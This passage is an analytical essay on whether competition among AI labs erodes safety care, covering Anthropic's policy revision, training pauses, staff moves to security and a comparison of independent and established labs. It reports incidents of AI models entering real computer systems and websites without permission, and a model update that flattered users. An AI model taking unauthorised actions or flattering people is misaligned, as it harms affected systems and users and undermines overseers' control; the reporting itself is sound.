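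Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, was harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on, sometimes when deciding whether to work there. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Both men objected that Anthropic had gained trust from a commitment it then abandoned, which makes its next commitment harder to believe, though neither wanted it to follow the old policy regardless of the consequences. Trust matters here because the new promises work only if labs can believe one another's claims about safety.

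None of these documents refers to a lost platform. Anthropic, founded in 2021, says it fears being too far behind to influence how others build AI. Its argument resembles Tan's saviour premium. Lawfare similarly argues that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic's need for revenue also gives it a reason to keep going, so its moral and commercial arguments are hard to separate.

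### Cases of restraint

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying it wanted more safety tests and did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later and became the best-known AI company in the world. The delay put Anthropic at a large disadvantage and did not prevent the race.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking. Selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. In June the company released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales. But the research group Epoch AI judged the model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic had little reason to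 fear that a competitor would take those customers. This fits the race models' prediction that a lab with a lead can be more careful. The restriction was also good publicity because it showed how powerful the model was.

The summer's accidents produced the first known pauses in training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models, too, had entered real computer systems without permission. It blamed three of the incidents on an outside company's test environment that was wrongly connected to the internet (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several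 weeks and had restarted most of them by September (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

These accidents slowed two leading labs, if only for weeks, although Tan doubted that a limited accident would slow a race. Neither lab had to stop alone for long, because both were dealing with the same kind of problem at about the same time. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

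Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Both were preparing to go public, so they had reason to reassure investors after an embarrassing summer. Adler told her that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

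Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, beginning in April. If competition were steadily reducing safety work, staff would move from safety to product teams, as they did at Microsoft in 2022.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The suspension is a sensible precaution, but it is weak evidence of how the company behaves under competition because it need not delay a product. It also makes the evaluations less useful for safety, since tests without the internet are less like real use.

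The clearest case so far came on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model follows human intentions and values). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

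*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. Unlike a change of wording, the delay and the transfers take time and staff away from releasing and building models.

The announcement came less than three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own danger threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based that judgement on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Under the February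 policy, crossing the threshold calls for security research, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and outside review, but does not by itself require a pause.

Anthropic therefore slowed down after dropping its promise to do so. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It can also end a pause whenever it likes, so competitors cannot plan around a decision that may change in January. Mowshowitz had written in the spring that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so, and six weeks is a borderline case.

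Some critics wanted much more. Over 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, which is a rough indication of how much it thinks it can slow down alone.

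### Whether care pays

If unsafe products lose customers, competition should make labs more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei is a biased source, but safety policies did spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it.

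The same essay concedes that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even the best current practice is far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer.

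Customers punish faults they can see, but their preferences can also help a faulty model get released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and withdrew it within days of users' complaints. OpenAI had gone ahead with the release partly because users in a small trial liked the new version, even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

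Customers cannot inspect how well a lab guards against a catastrophe that has not happened, and most would suffer from such a catastrophe whichever lab they had chosen. Businesses do care whether a model might damage their systems, so the accidents of 2026 probably gave labs a stronger commercial reason to control their models than to prevent, for example, a foreign government from stealing one.

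Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced the November delay, which is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which it has not confirmed. The rise could have been a response to the delay, the rumours, or general excitement about the company's stock market debut that month.

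### Established companies and independent labs

The public record shows the same kinds of behaviour at labs owned by established technology companies and at independent labs. If memory of past platform shifts were the main reason for taking less care, the two groups should behave differently.

| Practice | Owned by established companies | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Quick launches close to a rival's event | Google's Bard, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 |
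| Less testing or later disclosure | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report, 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gave testers days for o3, 2025 |
| Precautions that depend on competitors | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025, and Anthropic, from 2023 |
| Restraint | Google kept LaMDA from the general public, 2021–22 | Anthropic held back Claude, 2022, and both labs paused some training, 2026 |

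Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand, so publishing late may not have meant testing less. The other rows have similar complications. But OpenAI and Anthropic had no inherited fear, yet they did things that such fear is supposed to explain. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for the danger of a race to the bottom. Ordinary rivalry between current competitors explains most of this record.

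The order of events supports the same conclusion, since the chatbot race began between two young companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The New York Times reported that some OpenAI managers had worried a competitor would release a chatbot first, and Anthropic did have one ready. OpenAI, which had no platform, then released the chatbot that alarmed Google.

The large companies' inherited fear could still make the race worse by putting pressure on independent labs. Microsoft pressed OpenAI for revenue before its next investment, and when the large companies move fast, everyone else believes they have less time. An independent lab that hurries because Google is hurrying is responding to Google's fears as well as its own. Comparing independent labs with the large companies cannot detect this effect, because the pressure would reach both groups.

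The comparison also rests on a handful of incidents that reporters heard about. OpenAI's staff have talked to the press more than most, which may make its testing look worse than that of quieter labs. A fair comparison would need three dates for every model: when the company finished changing it, when testers first had access, and when customers did. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could collect these dates. If missing an earlier platform shift makes a company more likely to cut testing, then when a competitor announces a launch that threatens all labs equally, testing time should shrink more at Microsoft and Meta than at labs that never missed one.
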